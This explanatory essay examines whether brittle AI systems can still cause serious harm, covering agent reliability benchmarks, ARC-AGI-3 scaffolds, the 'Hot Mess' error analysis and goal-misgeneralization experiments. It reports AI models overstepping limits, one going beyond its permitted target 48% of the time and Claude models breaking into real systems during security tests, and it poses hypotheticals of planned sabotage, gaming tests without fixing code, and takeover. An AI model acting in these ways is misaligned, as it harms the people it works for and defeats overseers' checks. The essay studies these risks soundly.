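# Does harmful AI misbehavior require broad competence in novel situations?

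## The inference from brittleness to safety

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is brittle if its performance drops sharply when conditions differ from those its developers trained or tested it on. Many current systems are brittle. Some people worry that these systems will fail without warning where failure would do serious harm. Others find brittleness reassuring, because a system that performs badly in unfamiliar conditions seems incapable of wrecking an economy, let alone taking control from the people who built it.

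The comforting lesson is an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. The system does badly in novel situations.
2. Doing serious harm requires doing well in novel situations.
3. So the system cannot do serious harm.

In this argument, a novel situation is one that differs from training and testing in a way that matters to the task. The conclusion follows if both premises are true and their words keep the same meaning throughout. A system that succeeds only one time in ten does badly by any ordinary standard, but the conclusion requires "badly" to mean something like "never well enough to do the damage". That is a much stronger claim than most people have in mind when they call a system unreliable.

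### Brittleness and breadth

Developers train most modern AI systems by running a program on many examples, or letting it practise, and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs are good by some measure. The examples cover certain conditions in a certain mix, which statisticians call a distribution. The mix can change once the system is in use. A brittle system performs badly after such a change, which is called a distribution shift.

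An everyday example occurred in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses and traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped short of the junction with their hazard lights blinking, others stopped in the middle of it, and human drivers swerved around them. Waymo suspended the service.

These cars had encountered dark traffic lights before. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's own account, attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dead lights. Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, reproduced a passage in which the company explained that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally sends a request to confirm the choice. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but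 a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars sat waiting for an answer. Some also blocked each other, which is hard to undo if the operator handles each car separately.

So the system could handle one dark light but not thousands at once, at least not smoothly. Even when every part of a situation is familiar, the quantity or combination can be new, so it is hard to say in advance where a system's competence ends.

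A stalled taxi is also a reassuring example of brittleness, because the vehicle stops when it meets something new and causes only a traffic jam. Many systems don't stop, and one that continues at full speed in the wrong direction is just as brittle.

Brittleness is different from narrowness. Narrow competence is high skill in one domain without comparable skill elsewhere, while broad competence is the ability to do many kinds of task well, including in novel situations. Waymo's cars are very narrow, since they only drive, and only in certain cities, but they are dependable within those limits. Waymo reports that its cars drove about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By its own comparison with average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off.

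Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are the reverse case. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the technology, told GZERO Media that they are arguably the most versatile AI technique anyone has developed and also "the least reliable AI technique that's ever gone mainstream". Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, attributes the contrast to the order in which developers pursued range and reliability. Waymo began with safety drivers in suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather was predictable, and used the data from each stage to expand to the next. LLM developers released models with a wide range of abilities without first making them reliable. Rabanser and colleagues (2026), cited by Skorburg, found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

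An LLM can do many kinds of tasks, but how well it handles novel situations varies from task to task and from one attempt to the next. Whether it has broad competence therefore has no clear yes-or-no answer, and anyone who takes "brittle" to mean "can only do one thing" will misjudge it.

### How much harm, and by what route

"Serious harm" is as elastic as "badly", so it needs a scale.

- **Local:** the damage stays with the people, firm or place close to the event. A fatal crash is local, and so is one company's ruin.
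- **Mass-casualty or economy-wide:** many people die, or the damage spreads through an economy, but society can recover.
- **Irrecoverable:** humanity dies out, or people permanently lose the power to run their own affairs.

Harm at the local level ranges from minor, such as a blocked junction, to serious, such as a death. No exact number of deaths separates one level from the next. The most important distinction is between harm people can recover from and harm they cannot. Skorburg also draws this distinction, using terms from the philosopher Toby Ord.

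With that in place, the conclusion of the argument splits into three versions:

- **(A)** A brittle system can do no serious harm of any kind.
- **(B)** A brittle system can do no serious harm by pursuing a goal that nobody intended.
- **(C)** A brittle system cannot take over, that is, gain power over humanity that people cannot take back.

A and B differ in how the harm comes about. Misbehavior is conduct that neither designers nor users intended. It includes plain blunders, which B does not address, as well as the pursuit of a wrong goal. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system stays competent in unfamiliar conditions but pursues a goal nobody intended. In misuse, by contrast, a person intends the harm and uses the AI system to cause it.

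If A is true, so is B, and if B is true, C is almost always true as well, because a takeover would be about the worst thing an unintended goal could lead to. The exception is a takeover that a person ordered. Refuting C therefore refutes B, with the same exception, and refuting B refutes A. The reverse doesn't hold, so a fatal error by a brittle system refutes A without affecting B or C. People often talk past each other because one side has a decent argument for C, that chatbots cannot take over the world, while the other has a list of accidents that count against A, and they can both be right. An argument for C does not show that it is safe to connect a chatbot to a power station.

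C also does not cover all of the irrecoverable level, because people might gradually hand over control by relying on AI systems, without any system seizing it.

### Who has argued what

Alan Bundy, a professor of automated reasoning at the University of Edinburgh, fully accepted the first premise, and it worried him. In a 2017 article in *Communications of the ACM*, he denied that superintelligence threatens humanity. He argued that this fear assumes intelligence is a single scale, like IQ, and that machines are moving up it. Following the philosopher Aaron Sloman, he held that there are many kinds of intelligence and that AI advances in each separately, so a program built to play Go can still only play Go. He saw the danger in people who "ascribe too much intelligence to narrowly focused AI systems".

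Bundy's example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile shield of the 1980s. Its first design would have detected Soviet missiles and fired on them with no human in the loop. Earlier warning systems had raised false alarms over flocks of birds and the rising moon, but humans had been there to call off any response. Bundy and other Edinburgh computer scientists raised this concern with British defence scientists, who admitted they agreed, and the project later became more sensible.

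The machine in this story could cause harm without any skill in novel situations. A sensor that mistakes the moon for a missile, connected to a trigger, would be enough. The case is only suggestive evidence against A, because nobody built the automatic version and people caught the error. Bundy's forecast that AI would keep developing in separate silos has held up less well, because individual LLMs have since become good at many different things.

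Marcus made a similar argument about LLMs in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), just after the release of GPT-4. The essay separates the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with roughly the full range of human abilities, from the risk of "mediocre AI", which is unreliable but widely used. How much harm mediocre AI can do depends on how many people use it and on its access, meaning the permissions, tools and physical controls through which it can change things. "The critical variable is not intelligence but power", Marcus wrote, and a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. A startup had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool. Much of the essay is about misuse by criminals and terrorists, which does not bear on what a brittle system does unprompted, but the point about access does, and it is a direct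 objection to the second premise.

By 2026 Marcus had taken a harder line on policy but kept the same diagnosis. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the problem with current and near-future machines is that they are too unreliable, not too smart, and that people are rapidly giving them too much power. Marcus considers catastrophe a real risk, for example through hacks that destroy critical infrastructure, but thinks extinction is unlikely because humans live all over the planet, are resilient, and would fight back. These reasons don't depend on AI being brittle. A day later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) added that nobody has convincingly explained how even a superintelligent machine with a motive would kill everyone. This argument is about extinction, so it doesn't rule out a takeover that leaves most people alive.

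In October, after news of further incidents with AI agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision), *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) compared them to cars with defective brakes. The comparison implies that brittleness makes agents more dangerous, just as brakes that work only some of the time make a car more dangerous.

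Other writers accept that AI can cause harm but think the harm is limited. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) concedes that narrow systems can have dire consequences but holds that these are "limited in scope", because the danger stays inside the system's domain. How reassuring that is depends on the domain, which could be missile defence. The computer scientist Cal Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he treats that summer's attacks on the AI company Hugging Face, which came out of OpenAI's experiments with hacking agents, as typical of near-future harm. That description is fair, but one incident cannot show how bad the next could be. In ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* (2026), the Northwestern professor Dan Linna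 says any real threat would require AGI, which is still "many breakthroughs away". Hank Hoffmann, who chairs computer science at the University of Chicago, also sees no threat to humanity from AI by itself, but he worries about AI writing software faster than people can verify it, because power grids and financial networks depend on software.

A claim close to B appeared in 2024, when researchers at the universities of Bath and Darmstadt published a study of what language models can do. Business Biscuit quoted one of them as saying that the fear of a model doing something "completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous is not valid". Iryna Gurevych, the Darmstadt professor on the project, cautioned that the results did not mean AI was no threat. The Hugging Face attacks are hard to reconcile with the first researcher's statement.

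El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reviewed the known faults of current models, including confident falsehoods and flattery of the user, and classed them as ordinary engineering problems that give no evidence of a machine able to make humanity obsolete. A made-up citation is indeed no sign of a hidden plan, but it doesn't show that a model is safe either. El Louadi's evidence also stops in November 2025, before the summer of attacks that Newport describes.

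In *AI's Reliability Gap* (2026), Witkin makes the clearest recent case that unreliable AI is not a catastrophic threat. On realistic tests, AI models cannot yet do most office work dependably. Witkin argues that a system that fails at office work will also fail at taking over the world, which would be far harder because it would take "thousands, or even millions of high-precision, high-stakes executions". The essay applies the same reasoning to extinction, whether intended or not. But it also warns that good average scores can hide "catastrophic failure modes" that make real-world use riskier than it looks, so Witkin does not support A.

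Skorburg builds on this but draws a more limited conclusion. Because "any takeover scenario requires the AIs to be reliable enough to pull it off", Skorburg argues that the gap between capability and reliability protects people from a sudden takeover "for now". Skorburg still considers a recoverable catastrophe likely, perhaps from unreliable agents connected to weapons or infrastructure, and sees the most plausible existential risk in handovers that people cannot easily reverse. Skorburg therefore accepts C for the time being but flatly rejects A. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also supported C for the systems of its day, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

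None of these writers defends A. People mostly use it as a mental shortcut when they hear that a chatbot has failed at a simple task and stop worrying about what else it might do.

### Two different kinds of premise

The first premise is empirical. Whether it is true depends on the system and the situations, and it can become false over time. Skorburg expects the reliability gap to close eventually. Witkin thinks it will probably last well into the future but admits that nobody can say so with real confidence.

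The second premise is about what causing harm requires, so more measurement of AI systems will not settle it. It is also a different claim in each version. In A, it has to hold for every serious harm, so one clear counterexample defeats it. In B, it is more plausible, because pursuing a goal to damaging effect takes some skill, though possibly only skill in familiar surroundings. It is strongest in C, because a takeover would have no precedent to learn from and people would be trying to stop it.

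## How reliable current AI systems are, and how they fail

The argument that AI systems are safe because they are brittle assumes that they do badly in novel situations. This is less true of the systems of late 2026 than of those a year earlier. The best now solve unfamiliar puzzles in fewer moves than the typical person, but agents from only months earlier often failed when repeating a task they had just completed.

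### The same task, a different result

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the second problem in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and 2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the rest.

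Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. They grouped their twelve measures under four headings taken from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. Consistency means getting the same result under the same conditions. Robustness means coping when conditions change. Predictability means that an agent's confidence indicates when it is likely to fail. Safety, in the narrow sense used here, means that its failures do limited damage.

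Outcome consistency, one of the twelve metrics, measures how repeatable an agent's results are, regardless of its skill. If an agent solves a task in a share *p* of its attempts, it scores (2*p* − 1)² on that task, and its overall score is the average across tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds every time or fails every time. It scores 0 if it succeeds half the time, and (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, if it succeeds 80% of the time.

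An ordinary success rate doesn't show this difference. Suppose two agents both succeed in 80% of their attempts at ten tasks. One always solves the same eight and always fails the other two, so it scores 1. The other solves each task four times out of five, so it scores 0.36. An employer can give the first agent only the eight tasks it always solves. The second agent can do all ten tasks, but the employer can't rely on it for any of them.

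The safety argument holds only if AI agents never perform well enough to do the damage. Low consistency is evidence against this, since an agent that fails every time would have a perfect consistency score.

Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in every model. They ran each task only five times, which if anything makes the agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of passing a task will often get a 4–1 or 5–0 split by luck, so its consistency score would average 0.2 instead of 0. They also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice wherever the provider allowed it. For those models, the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and server load. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

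Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended.

Most models coped well when a tool timed out or a data field was renamed, but surprisingly, many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. A human clerk would treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as the same request. A rewording is hardly novel in the sense the first premise needs, because nothing that matters to the task has changed. So some of what people call brittleness has little to do with novelty, and an operator who watches only for unusual conditions will miss the failures that happen in familiar ones. The good results on timeouts and renamed fields are also limited, because the tests covered only some of the changes an agent meets in practice.

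Newer models were better calibrated, which means that when they reported 80% confidence, they succeeded about 80% of the time. But an agent can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which tasks it got wrong, for example if it reports 80% on every task and succeeds on 80% of them. On GAIA, the ability to tell successes from failures did not noticeably improve, and in some of the most recent models it got worse.

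The trend was better on safety. Another language model checked the τ-bench transcripts for broken rules, such as a skipped identity check or an unauthorized change to a booking. The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model, and severe violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have an excellent average.

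The study covers two benchmarks, each with one software setup, and the model that judged safety can make mistakes. Even a severe violation can also do only limited harm at an airline's booking desk.

Newer models may have improved on this measure. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

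Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability means little without a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. If the operator changes the model, the tools or even the prompt, the old evidence may no longer apply. OpenAI's result of zero is good news about the conditions it tested, but it doesn't establish how the model behaves with other tools and targets.

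### Puzzles with no instructions

Airline refunds are not a novel situation, so none of this tests the first premise directly. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games, comes much closer. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of machine reasoning, announced it on March 25, 2026.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a list of legal actions at each step. It gets no rules and no stated goal, so it has to act, see what changes, guess what the game is about, and revise the guess. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game. A score of 100% means the agent finished every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

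At launch, the best verified score on the games that ARC Prize uses for official testing was 0.51%. In the spring of 2026, the foundation reviewed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, both models still scored below 1% because of three recurring kinds of mistake. These two models are also among the newest that Rabanser's group tested. The first premise described them well at that time, since they were inconsistent at ordinary tasks and did very poorly in unfamiliar games.

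The leading models' scores rose sharply within months. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above 97% in November.

The highest scores depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory (ARC Prize calls it a harness). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation now tests models in two ways. The standard setup is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other setup, called the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that the developer designed for its own model, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress the history when it gets long. *ARC Prize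 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports standard scores for several of the newest models, and the gap between the two setups is large for all of them.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score varied erratically with reasoning effort, from 35.2% with none to 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. The model could evidently work out the games, but without a good memory it often lost track of its progress.

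OpenAI had noticed the effect before GPT-6. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, from July, attributes the improvement to retaining the model's reasoning and compressing its history. It also gives the case for the plain setup, which makes a model's weaknesses easier to see and comparisons between companies fairer. The plain setup is therefore the one to use for ranking models, but anyone assessing what a model might do in the world has to consider the best scaffold that someone is likely to build.

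Zeng and colleagues built a better scaffold that same summer. It has the model write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With the new scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public practice games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with no further training, though some of the gain came from a second try at the games that went badly. Treating the 13% as a limit on what GPT-5.6 could do in unfamiliar surroundings would have proved wrong within weeks, and inferring that a model is safe because it failed a test risks the same mistake.

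Not every current model can do this. The foundation's table lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42%, both from October. A DeepSeek model from the same month scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Low scores for cheap or open models may reflect the scaffold as much as the model, however. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that agents using an open-source model on a single graphics card, with no internet connection, reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. The agents tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and kept files of what they had confirmed and ruled out.

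The foundation had expected people to stay more efficient than machines even after machines learned to finish the games. It had tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, so it was not finishing levels by trying every option.

These are still games, and ARC Prize says that ARC-AGI-3 "does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world", since each game has fixed rules and a definite goal. The same action in the same position always has the same effect, a wrong guess wastes a few moves, and nobody is trying to stop the player. Gary Marcus made a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the day the system's results came out. He called the system impressive but wrote that nobody knows how robust its ability is, which he considers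 the key question. He expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

That is a reasonable expectation, and Rabanser's results lend it some support, but the newest models they cover came out before GPT-6. GPT-6 may be as inconsistent at office work as its predecessors, or its reliability may have jumped along with its puzzle scores. The ARC results do rule out the first premise as a general statement about AI, because the best systems do well in at least one large class of novel situations. Someone who wants to keep the premise has to narrow it to messy, open-ended situations, or to dependable rather than occasional success.

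### Bias, variance and the "hot mess"

Whether a system's failures push in a consistent direction is a separate question from how often it fails. The direction matters for version B of the argument, which holds that a brittle system can't do serious harm by pursuing a goal nobody intended. Randomly scattered failures look like accidents, but if failures keep pushing the same way, something that works like a wrong goal may be causing them.

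Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into something measurable. They used an old result from statistics that splits a system's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It runs from 0, when all the error comes from bias, to 1, when all of it comes from variance.

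Suppose the right answer is 0. One model always answers 2, another answers 2 or −2 with equal chance, and a third answers 1 or 3 with equal chance. Error here means the average squared distance from the right answer.

| Model's answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| +2 or −2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
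| 1 or 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The first two models are equally wrong, but averaging many answers reduces the error of only the second. Its average gets close to 0, while the first model's average stays at 2.

Most of the real tasks don't have numerical answers. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers treated each answer as a set of probabilities over the options and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Bias² is the divergence between the correct answer and the model's average answer, and variance is the typical divergence between that average and a single answer. To get one figure for a set of questions, they divided the total variance by the total error.

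The questions came from GPQA, a test of scientific reasoning, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The models also fixed reported problems in real software from SWE-bench, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to check the results. Other questions were about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open Qwen3 family. They collected at least 30 responses to every question unless they noted otherwise.

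These models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. On every task, inconsistent answers made up a larger share of the error when the chains were longer. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently nearly every time, which is at least weak evidence against a settled drive to keep itself running.

Long reasoning chains are also a sign of a hard question, and a model tends to guess when a question is too hard for it. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) argues that the results of this experiment therefore do not settle the hot mess paper's conclusion. Hägele and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem by also comparing responses to the same question, split into those with longer and shorter reasoning than usual. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same.

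That accounts for differences between questions, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes the scatter. A model may reason for longer on a particular attempt because it has already become confused. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4, which fits this explanation better. If longer reasoning caused the scatter, error-incoherence should have risen.

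Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more systematic than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were less systematic, though this trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move toward it steadily.

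### Accidents or wrong goals?

Hägele and colleagues expect, based on these results, that AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehavior but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, version B gains some support.

RobertM (2026) soon criticized the forecast in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objecting that the "Hot Mess" paper switches between its technical meaning of "incoherence" and the ordinary one, and that its conclusions about future AI would be unjustified even if the experiments had come out the other way. The first objection is strong, as simple arithmetic shows.

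If a system either behaves well (scored 0) or misbehaves (scored 1) on a task, and it misbehaves in a share *q* of its runs, then its bias² is *q*² and its variance is *q*(1 − *q*). These add up to a total error of *q*, so its error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is 1 − *q*. An agent that worked faithfully in 99 runs and sabotaged the hundredth would have an error-incoherence of 0.99. By this measure its behavior would count as almost entirely accidental, even if it had planned the sabotage carefully. If GPT-5.6 Sol's 48% rate of exceeding its permitted target held on a single task, its error-incoherence there would be 0.52, but that figure would not show how purposeful the model was when it exceeded the target.

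The measure compares separate runs, but someone worried that a system has a wrong goal wants to know what happens within one run. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems will probably fail in "inconsistent ways that do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". Their data support the prediction that failures will be inconsistent. The claim about goals needs evidence about whether a system's actions within a run serve some purpose, and final answers to exam questions can provide little of it.

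Because error-incoherence is variance's share of total error, it can rise even as a system gets steadier. Suppose a model has bias² of 4 and variance of 4, and its successor has 0.1 and 0.9. Variance has fallen by more than three quarters, but error-incoherence has risen from 0.5 to 0.9. Rising error-incoherence and agents that stay coherent for longer can therefore both be real, which answers a reader who commented on *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the premise was ridiculous because the whole industry is working on such agents. For the same reason, a rising share gives no reason to expect more accidents.

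*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) accepts the main observation but objects that the measure lumps together failures with different causes and remedies. The objection seems right, and it limits the practical use of the forecast, because an operator who knows only that a failure will be "incoherent" doesn't know what to guard against.

The paper itself describes its most serious limitation. Bias can arise because a model falls short of the objective its developers trained it on, or because that objective differs from what they wanted. The second source hardly exists in benchmarks with a known correct answer. Hägele and colleagues saw no meaningful gap of this kind in their tasks, but they worry that where developers do specify the objective badly, this part of the error would come to dominate as models improve and get better at scoring well on the wrong measure.

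SWE-bench shows how such an error could escape notice. The researchers counted a solution as error-free if it passed all the tests, so an agent that found a trick to pass them without fixing the software would have had an error of zero. For this reason, the paper presents its findings as an argument for more research on badly specified goals, which is easy to miss in a summary that says AI will be a hot mess.

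The models Hägele and colleagues tested are also old. They did the work in the summer of 2025, before any of the systems that mastered ARC-AGI-3 existed, and the largest Qwen3 model in the study had 32 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The method would work just as well on newer models. But the forecast is about extremely capable systems doing extremely complex tasks, and trends among 2025 models are weak evidence for it, particularly since the trend with model size is noisy and reverses on easy questions.

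The paper gives version B modest support for tasks with a clear right answer and a well-chosen objective, but little support for other tasks. It gives version A no support, because industrial accidents are serious harm too, and the paper opens by observing that failures become more dangerous as people entrust AI with larger tasks.

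## Failing at a task and pursuing the wrong goal well

A system may score badly in an unfamiliar situation because its skills broke down or because it competently pursued the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) call the first a capability generalization failure and the second goal misgeneralization. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) credit an earlier version of this distinction to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2018 called the two kinds of failure benign and malign.

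Version B of the safety argument, that a brittle system can't do serious harm by pursuing an unintended goal, depends on this distinction. Langosco and colleagues write that an agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states", while a breakdown of skill risks only "accidents due to incompetence". If brittle systems always failed by breaking down, B would be true almost by definition, since they would have no skill left to use for a wrong goal. But brittleness is a drop in performance on the intended task, so an agent that skilfully does something else counts as brittle too.

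### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to high reward. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. It practised on 100,000 computer-generated levels, which were too varied for it to succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

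The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still jumped the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, but getting the coin and going right had earned the same points on every level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

To test whether the agent had instead learned to go to the wall, the researchers made the end wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. But another part of the program, which estimates how many points are still to come, gave its highest estimates at the wall and barely responded to the coin. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. Saying that the agent "has the goal of going right" therefore summarizes its behavior and doesn't imply that the program contains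 that instruction.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably in the tests, and more randomization helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Their original agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible, so it was probably hitting coins only by accident. An agent learned to find coins anywhere even when they varied the coin's position in training only within the last fifth of the level.

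The 2% figure doesn't carry over to other games, so it doesn't show that the problem is easy to fix. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three similar games in which a mouse moves through a maze, and varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. In two of the games, the wrong goal persisted until that share reached about 10%, while in the third, about 1% was enough.

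They also proved that rare counterexamples may not help. Suppose scores on each level run from 0 to 1, and a share *α* of the training levels distinguishes the two goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 point on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average is at most *α* below the best possible. Training never finds exactly the best agent. If it accepts any agent within *ε* of the best, and *α* is no larger than *ε*, it can accept the agent with the wrong goal. In use, the two goals may differ in a much larger share of situations, *β*. If the agent loses more than *C* in each of them, its average loss is more than *βC*. With *α* = 0.01, *β* = 0.9 and *C* = 0.8, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average in training but more than 0.72 in use.

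A possible remedy is to have a second program keep looking for levels where the agent falls furthest short of its best possible score, and to train the agent on those. In theory, a perfect version rules out goal misgeneralization. The versions Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested usually did better than ordinary training, but most still failed when the levels that reveal a wrong goal were rare enough.

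### Skill that survives the change

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more strictly. The system's behavior in the new setting must fit some unintended goal and not the intended one, and the system must have been capable of achieving the intended goal there. "Capable" means that the system would need little tuning to do the task well, compared with the training needed to learn it from scratch. If the system couldn't have done the task, the failure is a capability failure.

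In one example, researchers showed Gopher, a language model from 2021, ten sample dialogues about sums with two unknown quantities, in which the model asks for the missing values and then gives the answer. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It answered correctly once they replied, so it could do the arithmetic, but it behaved as though it had to ask at least one question first.

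In another example, an agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit colored spheres in the right order. It trained alongside a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they gave it a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, it navigated the obstacles well and followed the partner from one penalty to the next, even though it could see its score falling. An agent that moved at random would usually have scored about zero, so competence made the result worse.

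These experiments count against version B in its general form, because the agents had very little breadth. The CoinRun agent had learned only one game. Moving the coin put its goal to a new test, but the agent could still jump and dodge as it had in training. To pursue a wrong goal, a system needs enough skill to survive the change, but it doesn't need to handle new situations in general. Familiar skills can also meet an unfamiliar situation outside games, as in 2026, when Claude models misjudged their situation during security tests and broke into real systems.

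### Why better prediction can make things worse

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use a simple planner to show why fixing one of these failures does not necessarily fix the other. The planner has a learned transition model, which predicts the results of each action, and a learned reward model, which scores those results. It chooses the plan with the highest score.

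Suppose it has three plans to choose from, and the reward model badly overrates one of them:

| Plan | Actual value to people | Planner's score for the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | +1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | −10 | 5 |

If the transition model is useless, the planner in effect picks at random, and the average result is −3. With perfect predictions, it always picks plan C, and the result is −10. If the reward model had been right, the same improvement in prediction would have raised the result from −3 to +1. Better predictions make the planner more competent in both cases, but they help people only if the reward model is right.

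The recent jump in scores on unfamiliar puzzles is therefore good news about capability, but it isn't evidence about goals. The example also partly supports version B, since the incompetent planner does less harm on average than the competent one, though it still picks the worst plan a third of the time.

### How far incompetence limits harm

Incompetence mostly protects against bad outcomes that take many steps to reach. Suppose a disaster requires 20 particular moves in a row, and an aimless system makes each one with probability one half. Its chance of completing all 20 in a single run is about one in a million. If the disaster takes only one move, the same system has a one-in-two chance of causing it.

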